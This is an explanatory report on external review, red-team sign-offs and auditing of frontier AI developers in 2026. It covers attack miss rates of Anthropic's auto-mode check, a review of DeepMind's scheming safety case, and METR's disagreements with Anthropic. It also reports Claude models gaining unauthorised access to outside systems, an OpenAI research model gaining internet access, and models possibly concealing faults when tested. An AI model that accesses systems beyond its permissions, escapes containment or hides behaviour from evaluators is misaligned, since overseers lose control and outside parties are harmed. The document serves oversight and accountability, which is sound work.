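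The combined figure includes attacks that Anthropic had studied, so the result on the unseen set is better evidence. If the old version had also missed 12% of the unseen attacks, the new one would miss:

*0.12 × 0.5 + 0.88 × 0.02 = 7.8%*

On that assumption, most of the improvement carried over to new attacks. The 2% suggests that the check didn't just become stricter about everything, because a stricter check shouldn't start missing attacks it used to catch. But Anthropic gives no false rejection rate for the repaired check, so we don't know how often it rejects ordinary work.

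Anthropic doesn't state the number of attacks either. With 100 unseen attacks, about six results would have improved and two would have got worse, which could easily be luck. With 1,000, about 60 would have improved and 18 would have got worse, a difference too large to be luck. Anthropic also warns that the 7% miss rate is for attacks built to defeat the check and doesn't apply to everyday use.

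The pilot produced findings, a repair and a proper retest, which is good evidence that the testing caught errors, but it doesn't show that Apollo could have stopped anything. Anthropic does not mention a miss rate that would have delayed making auto mode the default.

A second outside test in the same article had a better result but is weaker evidence that the check works. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But ten attempts at one scenario are not independent tests, and if we count each scenario once, the true success rate for attacks like these could be as high as about 4%. The attacks also succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so the check had almost nothing to catch. An auditor should ask for the result with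 a safeguard switched off before crediting the safeguard.

### A review that came after the release

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by *scheming*, or secretly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. To do so, a model would need the stealth of a top human expert and a basic awareness of its own situation, and DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini didn't meet that standard.

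Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined the argument and reported their review in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people each worked on it about a day a week for three months. DeepMind clarified the main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a late draft, but they had no other contact with the company.

They challenged the premise that severe harm requires great stealth. In July 2024, one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Neither case involved stealth. Because both were accidents, they don't prove that a model could carry out a deliberate plan without stealth, but they do show that a single change can get past ordinary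 controls and do enormous damage. This weakens DeepMind's claim that those controls stop people from causing severe harm.

The reviewers also found moderate support for DeepMind's claim that Gemini couldn't reliably do the test tasks, but only weak support for its claim that Gemini lacked the same abilities in real use. DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm" or explained whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees.

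The review appeared in April 2026, when Gemini 2.5 Pro was already in use, so it could not have held back the release. Barrett and colleagues could not establish whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to deploy the model or had written it as research. If it was only research, no criticism of it could have changed the decision. An auditor should therefore find out which decision a document supported before asking how well anyone reviewed it.

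The reviewers also spent more time on the work because they lacked power. They write that in a closer arrangement they might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing analysis, but instead they did much of it themselves. DeepMind still deserves credit for publishing an argument detailed enough to criticise, since a company can avoid this kind of embarrassment by publishing nothing.

### METR's disagreements with Anthropic

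METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of Anthropic's models. In May, METR (2026) examined the argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a "no", and it judged the evidence inadequate. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

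The verdict records only an approval, so an auditor needs the detail to see that somebody had checked the survey answers.

The October review was lighter. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models with aims their developers didn't intend, had been low in July, mainly because the models had limited abilities. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

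Anthropic had the right to veto that review or cut any part of it. It cut nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But even an unused veto makes published reviews harder to interpret, because a developer can suppress the worst ones. An auditor therefore needs to know how many reviews the developer commissioned and how many were published.

In November METR published two more documents, after the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but says those models had plausibly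 already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for how much AI is speeding up AI research.

The reviewers could compare Anthropic's public report with its private one, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two differed. The public report put the speed-up at "not yet" a factor of two. The private report gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public wording wasn't false, but it didn't show readers how close the estimate was to two. Only someone with access to both versions could have pointed this out.

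Readers can't check METR's own judgment nearly as well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster, which is plausible, and METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. But redaction on this scale isn't inevitable. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies withheld nothing that mattered to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

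On 10 November, five days after the reviews, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on the progress it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones. The dissent may have sped up the announcement, but the dates alone don't prove it.

All three reviews covered models that people were already using, so METR could only disagree in public. Anthropic strengthened METR's ability to do so in October. Akinai (2026), in a Japanese news report, describes new terms under which six METR staff get nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis. These terms make the reviewers harder to silence, but the right to publish doesn't let them stop a release.

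Outside review can also expose a problem before the outsider has read anything. In 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet. In August, staff gathering transcripts to share with METR noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. METR's reviewers had caught nothing themselves, but without them Anthropic might have found the fourth incident later or not at all.

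### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has stopped work on its models more than once in 2026. In August it paused parts of its work on a model called Astra because of its hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model for that reason. OpenAI then assessed individual workloads before letting them resume, and many stayed paused until staff had moved them to safer systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. In September, OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for hacking ability, the first of its models to reach that level, which requires stronger safeguards.

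OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models a second time, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the controls now in place. Frontier models are trained without live internet access, and a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. A model must also pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

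The pauses are strong evidence that somebody inside OpenAI can stop expensive work, but weaker evidence about sign-offs, because the company was responding to dangerous abilities and an escape, not to a tester's refusal to sign. To judge the new reviews, an auditor would need to know how many ended in a delay or a refusal, and what the reviewers found each time.

The auditor would also need to know who can overrule the reviewers. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. In May 2026 OpenAI still described this framework as the foundation of its approach. A list of the recommendations the leaders rejected, with their reasons, would help the auditor. An empty list could mean that the leaders respect the group,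 or that the group recommends only what it expects them to accept.

No outsider could have ordered either pause or prevented OpenAI from ending it. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* points out that the August pause had no outside body to enforce it, and that Anthropic had withdrawn a similar pledge in February. Anthropic argued that the world becomes less safe if one developer stops while its rivals continue. If that is right, it is a reason to give the power to stop to someone with authority over all the developers, but it doesn't make a sign-off more reliable when the developer can ignore it.

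In November OpenAI also invited four outside groups to work inside the company. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine their own safety controls. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that the team may publicly explain the limits of its work. Another group, Transluce, has six weeks to assess how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the access looks much more restrictive than the "employee level" OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but praises the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them.

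### What a certificate is worth in California

The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let the state designate private organisations to certify AI developers, who could then have used the certificate as a defence in some lawsuits over injuries or property damage. Supporters could argue that this would reward developers for accepting inspection, and that the state could withdraw approval from a careless certifier.

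The defence would have protected a developer just as well after a poor inspection as after a good one, at least until the state noticed. A developer would have saved time and money by choosing a certifier who found no flaws over one who found ten. The defence would therefore have encouraged developers to seek a signature rather than a thorough inspection.

California enacted a later version in September 2026. An auditor can tell whether a liability benefit remains by checking the enacted text for a defence, a presumption that a certified developer took reasonable care, or a limit on damages. If the law contains none of these, the certificate loses much of its value in court, but a developer accused of carelessness can generally still offer an outside inspection as evidence of care. The injured person could use the same inspection against the developer if the report listed a flaw that nobody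 repaired.

AB 1405, another California bill introduced in 2025, proposed a public registry in which AI auditors would enrol with a state agency, and a way for people to report an auditor's misconduct. A registry makes it easier to find out who approved a system and whether others have complained about them, but enrolment doesn't show that an auditor is good at finding flaws. The registry would be more informative if each entry also listed the systems the auditor had approved and any serious incidents that followed.

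### Inspecting the signers

Financial auditing has long had the same problem. A company chooses and pays the firm that signs its accounts, and investors can't see how carefully the firm checked them. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the United States created a board in 2002 to inspect the auditors. Every year it inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients, and it inspects smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors choose some of the firm's audits, review the working papers, question the staff and decide whether the evidence justified signing the accounts.

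In 2023 the inspectors found that the auditor had lacked sufficient evidence in 46% of the audits they examined, and in 2024 they found this in 39%. The inspectors choose many audits that look risky, so the share among all audits is probably lower. A deficiency also doesn't mean the accounts were wrong, because a conclusion can be right even when the evidence offered for it is too weak, as in METR's May review.

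An inspector of red teams could work in much the same way:

1. Choose several past sign-offs, some at random and some because the stakes were high.
2. Obtain the exact version of the system that the team tested, with its notes and logs.
3. Repeat a sample of the team's tests and check that the results match the report.
4. Spend a few days trying new tests on the parts the team declared safe.
5. Ask what the team wanted to examine but couldn't, and who refused.

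Developers would have to preserve the tested version, because an inspector can't tell what the team missed by testing a model that has changed since the sign-off. The inspector would also have to keep the team from learning in advance which sign-offs it will check. The accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect, and staff revised some of the files beforehand. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges over this and over staff cheating on training exams.

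Red teams lack the detailed standards that accountants have, which seriously weakens the comparison. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" because there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI might escape human control. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can judge the evaluators and companies find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. An inspector with confidential access would still be useful where publication would reveal trade secrets, as in METR's November assessment. Until standards exist, that inspector can determine whether the evidence supports the team's conclusion, but has less basis for saying the team should have used another method.

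### Planting flaws for a red team

Inspectors can also measure a red team directly by planting flaws, as an auditor does with the clerk. At the benefits agency, someone outside the red team would prepare a sealed copy of the new software with ten planted flaws. One might switch off a safeguard for a rare type of claim, and another might change a number in the vendor's safety report. The red team would examine this copy along with a clean one, which would reveal false alarms. The team would know that flaws might have been planted, but not where.

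Planted flaws also allow a rough estimate of how many real ones remain:

*real flaws in total ≈ real flaws found ÷ share of planted flaws found*

If the team finds seven of the ten planted flaws and 14 real ones, the estimated total is 14 ÷ 0.7 = 20 real flaws, so the team has missed about six. With only ten planted flaws, the team's true catch rate could be from 40% to 89%, and the number of missed flaws could be from about two to 21. The agency can't draw a firm conclusion from one exercise, but it could combine the results of exercises on several updates.

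The method's main weakness is that its estimate assumes real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones. People can plant only flaws they can imagine, but the most dangerous flaw in an advanced model may be one that nobody has thought of, or one that the model conceals when it detects a test. Training a hidden fault into a large model is also expensive and may change the model's behaviour in ways that reveal the fault. Staff would have to keep the flawed copy isolated and destroy it afterwards, and the team would lose time it could spend looking for real flaws.

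The developer shouldn't prepare the test alone, since it could choose flaws that are easy to find or tell the red team where to look. A regulator or another red team could prepare it, with the developer's engineers helping under a duty of confidentiality.

At least one planted flaw should be serious enough to block the release. Some teams will find such a flaw but sign anyway and recommend repairing it later. If the team refuses to sign, the agency's managers should treat the refusal as real until the inspector reveals the test, so that the inspector can record whether they postpone the update, overrule the team in writing or look for another team.
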